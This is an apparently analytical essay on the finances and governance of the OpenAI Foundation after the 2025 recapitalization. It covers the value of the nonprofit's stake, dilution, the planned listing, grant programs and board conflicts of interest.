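**Timing.** The residual came last, so delay reduces its value more than that of the shares. Suppose the company pays out $1 trillion in equal amounts over 20 years, the caps do not grow, and the nonprofit discounts future money at 10% a year. In today's money, the residual is worth about $241 billion and the shares about $111 billion. That makes the residual worth a little over twice as much as the shares, compared with almost three times as much without discounting. The Foundation can also sell shares before the company pays out anything, while a right to unknown profits decades away would have been much harder to sell.

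New shares will dilute the Foundation's 26% stake. If they cut it in the same proportion as the 2025 funding rounds cut Microsoft's stake, the Foundation would be left with 21.6%, worth about $1.1 trillion if the company were worth $5 trillion. New investors would also have reduced the nonprofit's claim under the old capped-profit structure, but each new capped claim would have taken a fixed sum, however large the company became.

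A company with caps might attract less capital and so produce a smaller V. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, provides some evidence for this. It says that half of SoftBank's $40 billion investment depended on the restructuring and on lifting the cap on returns.

In the model, a capped company could have paid out less in total and still given the nonprofit as much as its shares do now. If the company without caps pays out $5 trillion, the Foundation's shares bring in $1.3 trillion. With C at $242 billion, a capped company would have had to pay out about $1.5 trillion to give the nonprofit the same amount, less than a third as much. After ten years' growth in the caps, it would have had to pay out $2.8 trillion. The fundraising argument is stronger for a less successful company. If the company without caps pays out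 $500 billion, a capped company would have to pay out $372 billion, about three quarters as much.

OpenAI could also have kept some caps and removed others. Levine pointed out in 2024 that it could have become a for-profit company and left Microsoft's old profit rights in place, with ordinary shareholders entitled to what remained. He thought this would be messy, because each new investor would have to value Microsoft's odd claim before buying shares. That is a real drawback, but the alternative was to let Microsoft share in all the profits above its cap.

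**Further changes to the caps.** OpenAI had already let some caps grow, and it might have loosened them again without compensating the nonprofit. At a V of $5 trillion with no growth in the caps, the shares would be better only if the old claim had less than about a 27% chance of surviving intact. If the caps grew for ten years, the threshold would be 37%.

But this risk is a poor reason to accept a low price. The nonprofit controlled the company, so its claim was in danger mainly because its own directors might agree to give it up. A homeowner shouldn't accept a low price for her house just because her agent might otherwise give it away. The new claim faces a similar danger. Mowshowitz doesn't expect OpenAI to honor the warrant, because he thinks the company has already taken the nonprofit's property once.

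Investors will often pay more for a stake that gives them control of a company. When OpenAI still planned to remove the nonprofit's control, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that experts disagreed on whether the nonprofit had to be paid for losing it. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, said the law did not require a separate payment. The law scholars Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz believed the nonprofit was owed compensation for everything of value it lost, including control.

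The disagreement matters less now that the Foundation has kept control. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's consent to sell material assets or change its stated mission. The Foundation should therefore be compensated only for any weakening of its control. For example, if full control is worth 20% of a $500 billion company and the new terms weakened it by a quarter, the Foundation should have received another $25 billion.

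The Foundation's control can also lower the price of its own shares. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* observes that even a weak legal duty to put humanity's interests above shareholders' makes investors nervous. The lower share price is part of what the Foundation pays for control, but it may be well worth paying because that control exists to serve the Foundation's mission.

### Published estimates of the old claim

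Transformer reported that in 2024 even valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. The reported offer at the time was a stake of about 25%, worth $37.5 billion. A range that wide makes sense because the nonprofit's claim on the residual worked like an option. If OpenAI had been certain to pay out exactly its $157 billion valuation, the nonprofit would have received about $3 billion from its own small capped claim and nothing from the residual. Any value above that $3 billion depended on the chance of much larger profits.

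Transformer's firmest figure for the value of the nonprofit's interest was an upper limit of $78.5 billion, half of the $157 billion valuation. That limit relied on Loui's inference from the nonprofit's tax filing that its interest was 50% or less.

The main weakness of this method is that the nonprofit's share of the profits was not fixed. The nonprofit was due about 2% of profits while investors were being repaid and all profits once the company had met every capped claim. The filing might have been correct about the nonprofit's current share and still have been a poor guide to the claim's value. Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI had chosen a description that suited it, since investors would not like to learn that most future profits belonged to the nonprofit (*The mask comes off at what price*, 2024).

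Mowshowitz considered four possible futures. In one, OpenAI builds AGI safely and earns far more than the caps allow. In the others, it builds unsafe AGI, loses to a competitor, or fails to build AGI and becomes an ordinary software company at best. He thought the safe-AGI future accounted for most of OpenAI's value, and that the nonprofit would receive most of the profits in that future. On that view, 25% of the company was too little even before any payment to the nonprofit for giving up control.

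One reader replied that OpenAI might build AGI safely and still earn very little, because a transformed economy might not have business profits or governments might tax them almost entirely. OpenAI had similarly warned investors that it "may be difficult to know what role money will play" in a world with AGI.

This is the best objection to valuing the residual highly. The shares would lose their value in such a world too, but they would also pay the Foundation in futures with smaller profits, where the residual would be worth nothing. If extreme profits can never arrive, or nobody can keep them, the nonprofit did well to exchange its claim for shares.

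Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete, illustrated the opposite possibility using estimates by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek's estimates, based on standard economic models, were that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Using Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely valued the company at $30.9 trillion. At that valuation, the residual would be about $30.7 trillion if the caps did not grow, and 26% of the shares would be worth $8 trillion.

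Mowshowitz dismissed the $30.9 trillion calculation as "deeply silly", partly because extra profits become less useful as they grow. But even a 1% chance of this outcome would make the residual worth about $226 billion more than the shares on average, before any discount for delay. The price investors paid limits how likely the outcome can be. If they had expected even a 2% chance of $30.9 trillion, that chance alone would have been worth $618 billion before discounting, more than the value they put on the whole company in October 2025.

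After the recapitalization, Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. He relied on reports that OpenAI might go public at a $1 trillion valuation, and on an old limit of about $272 billion for capped payouts, which he took from Levine. He left the full calculation to others. Levine's figure was actually the point at which Microsoft alone would reach its cap, and it was based on a guess about that cap. It happens to be very close to Schizer's total for all the capped claims.

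The $500 billion loss is too high for the valuation used in the exchange. Mowshowitz at first believed the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's own interest, but later corrected this. If the whole company was worth $500 billion and the Foundation received $130 billion of it, the nonprofit could have given up at most $370 billion.

Mowshowitz's lower estimate, a loss of $250 billion, is possible but depends on strong assumptions. It implies that the nonprofit's old claim was worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. A crude calculation that treats the $500 billion valuation as the total payout gives a loss of $128 billion. His estimate therefore requires either giving a lot of weight to the chance of extreme success or assuming that the company is worth much more than $500 billion.

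The Midas Project gave a wider range, saying the public had surrendered "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". It relied mainly on OpenAI's past statements, including Brockman's prediction that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would return to the world. Those statements describe what would happen if OpenAI succeeded, but an estimate of the claim's value in 2025 must also account for the probability of success. Still, the result of the crude shortcut falls within the Midas Project's range.

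The 2026 trial did not produce an agreed figure either. Musk sought up to $134 billion for the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, but the court dismissed his claims because he filed them too late. Schizer told the jury that the nonprofit had received unfair terms in its dealings with the company and Microsoft. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, responded that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI could supply much of the information for such an analysis by publishing the final caps, the warrant's formula and the profit projections its directors used.

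## What the Foundation's stake is worth and what can shrink it

The Foundation's first tax return since the recapitalization shows that on 31 December 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of the company's shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to the New York Times article that Slashdot excerpts. The total of about $167 billion makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

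### From $14 million to $167 billion

The nonprofit had about $14 million at the end of 2024, down from $21 million a year before, according to OpenAI's return for 2024. The increase since then was not all a gain, because the nonprofit already owned the residual in 2024, along with its own capped claim of about $6 billion. Since the total was only $14 million, both must have been valued in the accounts at close to nothing. The recapitalization replaced these rights with shares that investors had recently priced.

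The "rights" are almost certainly the warrant, because OpenAI lists only two holdings for the Foundation, the 26% stake and a warrant for additional shares, and the Times notes that the 26% does not include the rights. The calculation behind the $26.8 billion figure is not public, and more cautious assumptions about the share price could give a much lower value for the same warrant.

The value of the shares is easier to check. If $140.2 billion was 26% of the company, the whole company was worth about $539 billion at the end of 2025, 8% more than at the recapitalization. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced new investment at a higher valuation of $730 billion before the new money.

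### How the 2026 rounds changed the stake

The round closed on 31 March with $122 billion in committed capital and a post-money valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI (2026)). The earlier shareholders' part of the company shrank to 730/852, or about 86%. A holder of 26% who bought nothing in the round would be left with:

26% × 730 / 852 = 22.3%

That smaller percentage is worth about $190 billion, the same as 26% of $730 billion. Selling new shares at a fair price lowers an existing owner's percentage but not the value of their shares, because the company gains the new investors' money. Dilution costs the Foundation money when the company sells shares too cheaply or wastes what it raises.

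Some of this dilution may not have happened yet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the Foundation would hold about 23.2%.

In September, OpenAI went back to investors to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, and it now seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised the first $11 billion by 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). On 12 November, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, as relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a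 $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The round was still open on 1 December.

The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume all the committed money arrives, the company issues no other shares, and $1.25 trillion is a post-money figure.

| Date | Value of the company | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| December 2025 | $539 billion | 26% | $140 billion |
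| March 2026 | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 22% | $275 billion |

The Foundation's shares have therefore roughly doubled in value in a year, while its percentage stake fell by four points. Their estimated value depends heavily on a price that a few investors negotiate. OpenAI's retreat from a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion reduced the estimate by about $33 billion, more than the value of the entire warrant in the filing.

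Issuing shares to employees would lower the Foundation's percentage. If the company increased its share count by 3% a year this way, a 22% stake would fall to about 16% in ten years, even with no further funding rounds. The company gets work in return for these shares, but no cash.

The new shares also leave the warrant further from paying out than headlines about the company's value suggest. The company is worth 2.5 times as much as it was at the recapitalization, but its share price is only about 2.1 times as high. To pass ten times its recapitalization level by late 2040, the share price would now have to grow by about 12% a year, compared with 16.6% a year at the start. The warrant has still probably gained a good deal of value. Under the option-pricing assumptions that implied it covered 10% to 23% of the company, it would now be worth roughly $65 billion to $80 billion.

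### A cap table that shows 25.8%

In early April 2026, the investor Sheel Mohnot posted on X a table of OpenAI's owners that puts the Foundation's stake at 25.8%, and the figure has circulated since. At the $852 billion valuation, that stake would be worth about $220 billion, which is $30 billion more than it could be worth according to the dilution calculation.

LongPort's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* called the table a suspected leak and reported one outlet's view that it "looks authentic". Parameter noted that the table appears to draw on public filings and sales of existing shares, which would make it a reconstruction rather than the company's own register.

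The gap probably arises because the table combines percentages from before the round with a valuation from after it. The table gives Microsoft 26.79%, close to the "roughly 27 percent" in the October 2025 joint statement that Sherwood News quotes. A round of this size should have cut Microsoft's stake to about 23% unless it bought many new shares. But Nvidia's 3.47% matches the $30 billion it put into the new round. Amazon's 4.66% would be worth about $40 billion, which fits neither the $50 billion it pledged nor the $15 billion it pledged without conditions.

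OpenAI's own figure supports the lower estimate. In February, it said the new valuation had raised the Foundation's stake to "over $180 billion", and it would be unlikely to describe a $220 billion stake that way. The Foundation could have kept 25.8% only if it had bought shares or had a contract protecting it from dilution, and OpenAI has announced neither. Even so, the exact percentage will remain uncertain until OpenAI publishes its share count.

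Some coverage has repeated the error. Parameter (2026) multiplied Microsoft's 26.79% by $852 billion to value its stake at $228 billion. At 23%, the stake would be worth about $196 billion.

### Turning shares into money

The Foundation can get cash from its stake by selling shares or receiving dividends. It could also borrow against the shares, but it would then need sale proceeds or dividends to repay the loan.

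Selling is hard because OpenAI's shares do not trade on any exchange. The Foundation would have to find private buyers, and their demand seems limited. In the autumn round, OpenAI had trouble raising $30 billion at the price it wanted. The Foundation's shares are worth about nine times that sum on paper, and more than twice the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its largest round.

A large sale would also lower the price of the shares the Foundation kept. If it offered a tenth of its shares, worth $27.5 billion at the latest valuation, and buyers would pay only 80% of that price, it would receive $22 billion. At the new price, its remaining shares would be worth $198 billion, down from $247.5 billion.

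Selling shares also creates a conflict of interest. The Foundation would sell existing shares to raise money for the charity, often approaching the same investors at the same time as the company, which issues new shares to pay for computing and research. Most of the people deciding for the Foundation also sit on the company's board.

OpenAI seems unlikely to pay dividends soon. A company has no duty to pay them, and OpenAI has no profits to pay them from. Leaked accounts for 2025, reported by the blogger Ed Zitron and the Financial Times and summarized by Fortune (2026), show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. (GeekWire's figure of more than $20 billion for 2025 revenue may have been the annualized rate OpenAI had reached by December.) In the first quarter of 2026, the company spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue and lost nearly $7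 billion, according to PitchBook.

Revenue has grown quickly since then. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month in March, and by the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. But that rate had not risen in two months, and revenue for the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's internal projections, as EconoTimes reported on 4 December. Investors buying at a $1.25 trillion valuation are paying 25 times annual revenue, so they are counting on much more growth. If that growth does not come, the Foundation's stake could lose far more value than it has lost to dilution.

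Dividends would be an expensive way to fund a charity even if OpenAI became very profitable. With 22% of the shares, the Foundation would receive $1 billion only if the company paid out about $4.5 billion. The other $3.5 billion would go to Microsoft, SoftBank, employees and other shareholders. Directors who wanted to keep building data centers would have a strong argument against such a payout, and the Foundation could raise the same $1 billion by selling less than half of 1% of its shares.

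### Microsoft's share of revenue

Microsoft collects money from OpenAI before any shareholder does. Under the October 2025 terms, it continued to receive 20% of OpenAI's revenue. This share is calculated before costs, so OpenAI owes it even in a year when it makes a loss. On the 2025 figures, the share would have been about $2.6 billion.

In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly capped the revenue-share payments at a total of $38 billion. PitchBook called the cap the most important financial event before OpenAI's listing, and described the wider reset of terms with Microsoft as a swing of $70 billion to $97 billion. If the rate is still 20%, Microsoft will reach the cap once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in qualifying revenue. That would take less than four years at the current $50 billion a year. Without the cap, Microsoft would have kept collecting 20% of revenue for as long as the agreement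 lasted, or $40 billion a year if annual revenue reached $200 billion.

The cap benefits every other shareholder, including the Foundation. A 22% owner bears about $8.4 billion of a $38 billion cost. That is about 3% of a $275 billion stake, but it is large compared with any amount of cash the Foundation has had.

Microsoft now has uncapped shares in OpenAI like the Foundation's, as well as a capped claim that ranks ahead of those shares. So the nonprofit exchanged the residual for shares that still rank behind a capped Microsoft claim.

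### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft prospectus before investors or competitors can read it, and it does not oblige the company to go ahead. Later that month, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that the company might wait until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

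Private investors have since agreed to pay more than that, but the listing has still been delayed. In September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). People involved in the autumn funding round described it to The Next Web as an "opportunistic" bridge to the listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). The latest reports put the listing in the first half of 2027.

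The first benefit for outsiders would be information, because a US prospectus must include audited accounts, the number of shares, the holdings of every owner of more than 5%, and a description of outstanding warrants. That should settle whether the Foundation owns 22% or 25.8%, and it may also show how many shares the warrant covers and at what price.

The Foundation would also find it much easier to sell shares, though not immediately. Banks that manage a listing usually make existing owners promise not to sell for about six months, so the Foundation might have to wait until the second half of 2027 or later. Because it controls the company, US securities rules would then limit its routine sales in any three months to 1% of the company's shares or an average week's trading volume, whichever was larger. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1% is $12.5 billion, so the Foundation could raise at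 least $50 billion a year this way if the price held up. It could sell more through a registered offering. But Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board will often know things the market does not, and the law forbids trading on such knowledge.

A stock market listing would dilute the Foundation's stake further, since OpenAI would presumably sell new shares and Amazon's remaining $35 billion investment could fall due. The stake would also have a new market price every trading day, so the Foundation could no longer plan its spending around a valuation that changes only when OpenAI raises money. A bad month for technology shares might reduce the stake's value by tens of billions of dollars.

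If the Foundation sold shares, it would keep its power to appoint the company's directors, which comes from its separate Class N shares, but it would have fewer votes on anything that ordinary shareholders decide. Over time, it could end up controlling a company in which it had only a small financial interest. Other shareholders might dislike that, because they would lose more than its directors would from a decision that put the mission ahead of the share price.

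## How the Foundation turns shares into public benefit

Once the Foundation has raised cash from its shares, its board sets priorities, the Foundation approves and pays grants, and the recipients spend the money. By December 2026 the Foundation had approved commitments of about $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has not announced any sale, loan or dividend that would explain where the cash came from.

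The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million in savings, too little to cover its first grants. It awarded about $41 million that year and OpenAI promised to pay most of it by the end of December. The company may have donated the difference, or the Foundation may have sold about one in every 5,000 of its shares. Selling shares would let the Foundation set its own budget, whereas if it depends on donations, it can spend only what the company agrees to give.

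### The $25 billion commitment

On the day of the recapitalization, Taylor announced that the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment in two areas. The first was health and curing diseases, starting with open health datasets and funding for scientists. The second was "AI resilience", which he compared to the cybersecurity that protects hospitals, banks and power grids.

Beaty (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the $25 billion commitment had no time frame. It also named no recipients, so nobody was owed any of the money. In March 2026, Taylor gave the first yearly figure in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, writing that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. At that rate, investing $25 billion would take 25 years. It would take even longer to invest that much in the two areas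 the commitment covers, because part of the $1 billion was for jobs and community programs outside them.

OpenAI set the $25 billion commitment in dollars, not as a percentage of the Foundation's stake. It equaled 19% of the value of the Foundation's shares when Taylor announced it, and equals about 9% of their estimated value now. The Foundation may decide to give more as it gets richer, but it has not committed to that.

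### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Almost all of the 2025 money went through the People-First AI Fund, which gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations across the United States. The average grant was about $195,000, and recipients could spend it as they liked. Their work included job training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The year's total was more than five times the nonprofit's 2024 grants, but less than the $51 million it spent in 2018, when it ran the laboratory itself.

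The Foundation awarded another $9.5 million in grants in 2026, completing the fund's first $50 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. One grant went to Every Cure, which looks for new uses for approved drugs by using AI to score about 3,000 of them against some 18,500 diseases.

Much larger programs followed. In April, Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* announced more than $100 million for six research institutions, including the University of California, San Francisco, and the Arc Institute in Palo Alto (Local News Matters, 2026). In May, Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* announced an initial commitment of $250 million to measure AI's effects on the economy, help workers through the change and test ways to share the gains. Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* announced another $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, which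 aims to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states.

| Program | Amount | Recipients | Intended beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | 208 community groups, then a few larger nonprofits | People in the United States |
| Alzheimer's research | More than $100 million | Six research institutions | Patients anywhere, if the research succeeds |
| Economic futures | $250 million | Not named at launch | Workers and the public in many countries |
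| Hepatitis C care | $100 million | Common Health Coalition | Patients in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts at first |
| Weather forecasts for farmers | $60 million | Six universities and nonprofits | 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits | People in the United States |

The 2026 commitments in this table, including the last $9.5 million of the 2025 fund, add up to about $570 million. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a higher figure of $1 billion approved over eight months, but does not make clear where the number originated. The higher figure is plausible, since the OpenAI Foundation has also announced work on public health data, voice technology and city services. If it is right, the Foundation approved its first $1 billion several months ahead of schedule. But an approved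 commitment can take years to pay, and some of the money may never go out as grants. The $250 million for economic futures, for example, also covers work by the Foundation's own staff.

That staff is new. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health program, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, runs the work with civil society. In March the board was still looking for an executive director. In a later recruitment notice, the OpenAI Foundation called its team "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head for the Alzheimer's program it had already started funding.

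### The 5% rule for private foundations

US private foundations must distribute roughly 5% of the value of their investments each year, which would be about $8.4 billion on assets of $167 billion. The $41 million in grants for 2025, which Slashdot quotes from the tax return, was about 0.025% of assets.

That comparison is unfair to the Foundation, because it held the shares for only the last 65 days of 2025. The 5% rule counts an asset only for the part of the year in which a foundation owned it, and the foundation has until the end of the following year to pay. Under that rule, the Foundation would have owed about $1.5 billion for 2025, due by the end of 2026. Its payments so far would fall well short of that, though by less than a factor of 200.

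The gap for 2026 will be harder to explain by timing. The Foundation's shares were worth about $140 billion at the start of the year and an estimated $275 billion in November. Five percent of their value would be between $7 billion and $14 billion, payable by the end of 2027. At the pace of the past eight months, the Foundation would approve about $1.5 billion a year.

None of this is a legal obligation, because the payout requirement does not apply to public charities. Congress introduced it in 1969, partly because rich donors could take a tax deduction immediately while their foundations held the money unspent. Public charities are usually working institutions, such as hospitals and universities, or depend on gifts from many people who can stop giving if they see no results.

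That reasoning doesn't fit the OpenAI Foundation well. According to Beaty, it received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, so the public could hardly punish it by withholding donations. However, the usual test for a public charity measures the fraction of its support that comes from the public, and a small sum can be a large fraction if there is little other support. The test also excludes gains from selling investments, so the Foundation could sell billions of dollars' worth of shares without risking its public charity status. Very large dividends would count as investment support and might eventually put that status at risk.

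Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that the tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI is pursuing its mission. He thinks it is just as important to ask whether the product serves humanity as the nonprofit's founders envisioned. That is a fair reason not to judge OpenAI as a whole by its grants, but it doesn't determine how quickly the Foundation should spend, because ChatGPT would exist whether the Foundation gave away $1 billion or $8 billion a year.

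### Who counts as a beneficiary

The Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but many of its grants serve people in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's population. These include the two rounds of the People-First AI Fund and the hepatitis C program, which together total $200 million. The weather forecasts, the largest program aimed specifically at people in poorer countries, received $60 million.

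Spending is a crude measure of who benefits. The forecasting program for smallholder farmers comes to 60 cents per farmer over three years, but a good forecast of when the monsoon will begin can stop a family from planting too early and losing the crop. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* bases its case for the program partly on randomized trials in which farmers who received forecasts changed what and when they planted. Alzheimer's research in California could also help patients in India, if any treatment is affordable there.

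Grant recipients are often far from the people the grants are meant to help. The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, are among those paid to improve forecasts for farmers in Asia and Africa. Once the Foundation signs a grant agreement, the recipient may have a contractual right to the money, but the farmers have no such right, and neither do patients with hepatitis C in Louisiana.

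Individuals could benefit from the 2026 community fund only indirectly. Applicants had to be US public charities working mainly in the United States, usually with budgets of $500,000 to $10 million. Some could pass money on to smaller groups, but the terms in the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* did not allow them to pass it on to individuals. A woman in Ohio who loses her job to AI cannot apply, but she might get help from one of the grantees in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) if it works nearby and offers what she needs.

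Most of the programs also involve getting people to use AI. Applicants to the community fund did not need experience with AI, but they did need an interest in exploring it, so a food bank that only wanted to buy more food would have been at a disadvantage. Applicants could use another company's tools or none. But nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in an AI company, and wider use of AI tends to make that wealth grow, so the Foundation has a reason to prefer projects that use AI over equally good ones that don't. The grants can still be good ones, since AI may be the cheapest way to deliver a weather forecast, for example.

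### How fast to spend, who should decide and whether to pay people directly

A new charity has good reasons to start slowly. Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving, a large sum by the standards of philanthropy, but 5% of the Foundation's assets would be almost seventeen times that every year. Staff giving away money that quickly may fund weak projects or overwhelm small organizations. Waiting has also increased what the Foundation can give so far, because its shares roughly doubled in value within a year. The shares needed to fund a $1 billion grant in late 2025 could fund about $2 billion in grants now.

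But the same shares could lose half their value just as quickly, and some grants are needed urgently. Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that the window for getting the economic transition right "is shorter than we're used to". Taylor had justified the recapitalization by saying it gave the nonprofit resources before AGI arrives. If they are right, money for retraining workers or detecting dangerous pathogens may be worth much more in 2027 than in 2040.

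The demand for grants also suggests that the Foundation could have spent more at the start. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied to the 2025 community fund, and about 7% of them received grants in the first wave. Giving every applicant the average grant would have cost about $580 million, or 0.35% of the Foundation's assets at the end of that year. Many applications were presumably weak, but the fund could have been several times larger before it ran out of promising ones. A temporary advisory commission that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta had urged OpenAI to give its nonprofit significantly more resources, though its advice was not binding.

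Other critics are more concerned with who decides. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. This overlap creates a conflict of interest, which is most serious when a grant funds good work that could hurt the company. Taylor has said the Foundation will support independent testing of AI models, and Siddarth and Zaremba want to study taxes on extraordinary profits. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in OpenAI's newest model, or an economist who recommends a heavy tax on the company, would reduce the value of the Foundation's own shares.

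The Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently of the company. It could make that more convincing by letting an outside committee decide such grants, and it has already tried something similar. For the first round of the community fund, OpenAI used outside grantmaking experts and members of the advisory commission to help review applications. The board led the process of selecting grants for the remaining $9.5 million.

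A more radical alternative is to give the money directly to people. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined that some of the windfall from AI might reach individuals, and Siddarth and Zaremba are interested in giving people "durable claims on broad economic growth". They cite the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Their program would study and test these ideas, but it doesn't give anyone a claim on the Foundation's own shares.

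Dividing $167 billion among everyone on Earth would give each person about $20, once. If the Foundation instead paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $1 a year, and delivery costs might use up much of the money. Cash would also do little for some of the problems the Foundation has chosen to work on. A highly effective cure for hepatitis C has existed for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. Makanju attributes this to barriers in access, diagnosis and follow-up. A clinic that finds those patients could help them far more than $20 would.

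Direct payments look better if they go only to very poor people, who often know best what they need. US law allows charities to give cash to people in need, but a payment to everyone, including the rich, would be hard to justify as charity. Direct payments also look better as the sums grow. If the nonprofit had kept its old claim and collected a residual of $4.8 trillion, dividing it equally would have given every person alive almost $600.

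## Who can hold OpenAI to the promise

Nobody has a legal right to collect $600, or any other sum, from the Foundation. OpenAI made its 2019 promise to its own nonprofit, and it agreed to new conditions with two states as part of its 2025 recapitalization. A critic could still argue that the nonprofit should never have let its claim shrink, or that OpenAI is breaking the new conditions. Either complaint would have to come from someone with the legal power to bring it and a reason to do so.

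### The Foundation and its directors

The Foundation has the strongest position on paper, because its Class N shares let it appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written consent to issue more Class N shares or rewrite its governance guidelines. The company must also lend staff and technology to the Foundation without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

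The difficulty is that nearly the same people run both organizations. All of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run financial companies, were joining both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that their companies are customers prominent enough for OpenAI to profile on its website.

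If the company decided in 2040 that the warrant covered fewer shares than the Foundation expected, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to sue, and nine of its eleven members would also be responsible for the company's defense. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four of the nine to join them for a majority. The board could leave the decision to the two of them, but the nine would first have to agree to that. The board also has the power to dismiss the company's directors, but nine of its members would be voting on their own jobs.

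Even if all nine are honest, they would be judging their own work, because they hear the company's forecasts and help make its decisions. Some also have money at stake elsewhere. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings.

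OpenAI's answer rests mainly on the directors' legal duties. It agreed that Foundation directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and that anyone on both boards will take yearly training on this. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. OpenAI also gave the company the same mission as the Foundation, and on safety and security questions the company's directors may consider only that mission. Someone on both boards should therefore reach the same decision about a dangerous model in either role.

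This works much less well for financial decisions. When the company's directors set the price of new shares or interpret the warrant, they may weigh the interests of all shareholders, and the Foundation's gains may come at the others' expense. CalMatters asked OpenAI in 2025 for details of any further safeguards for the Foundation's independence and got no reply.

Overlap between the boards has an advantage, since directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. A wholly separate board of part-time members might learn of problems late or not at all. As a compromise on safety, OpenAI lets Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, attend all of the company's board meetings without being a director. Christiano joined the same committee in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for naming a second director who would serve only the Foundation.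 He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and is an unusually well-qualified internal critic.

When the recapitalization closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since supplied some evidence, testifying in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. That is real influence over the company, though he did not say how long the delays were or what they cost.

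There is no comparable example involving money. The only well-known case of the nonprofit's board using its full power against management is its dismissal of Altman in 2023, which was reversed after a few days. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

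### What OpenAI agreed with Delaware and California

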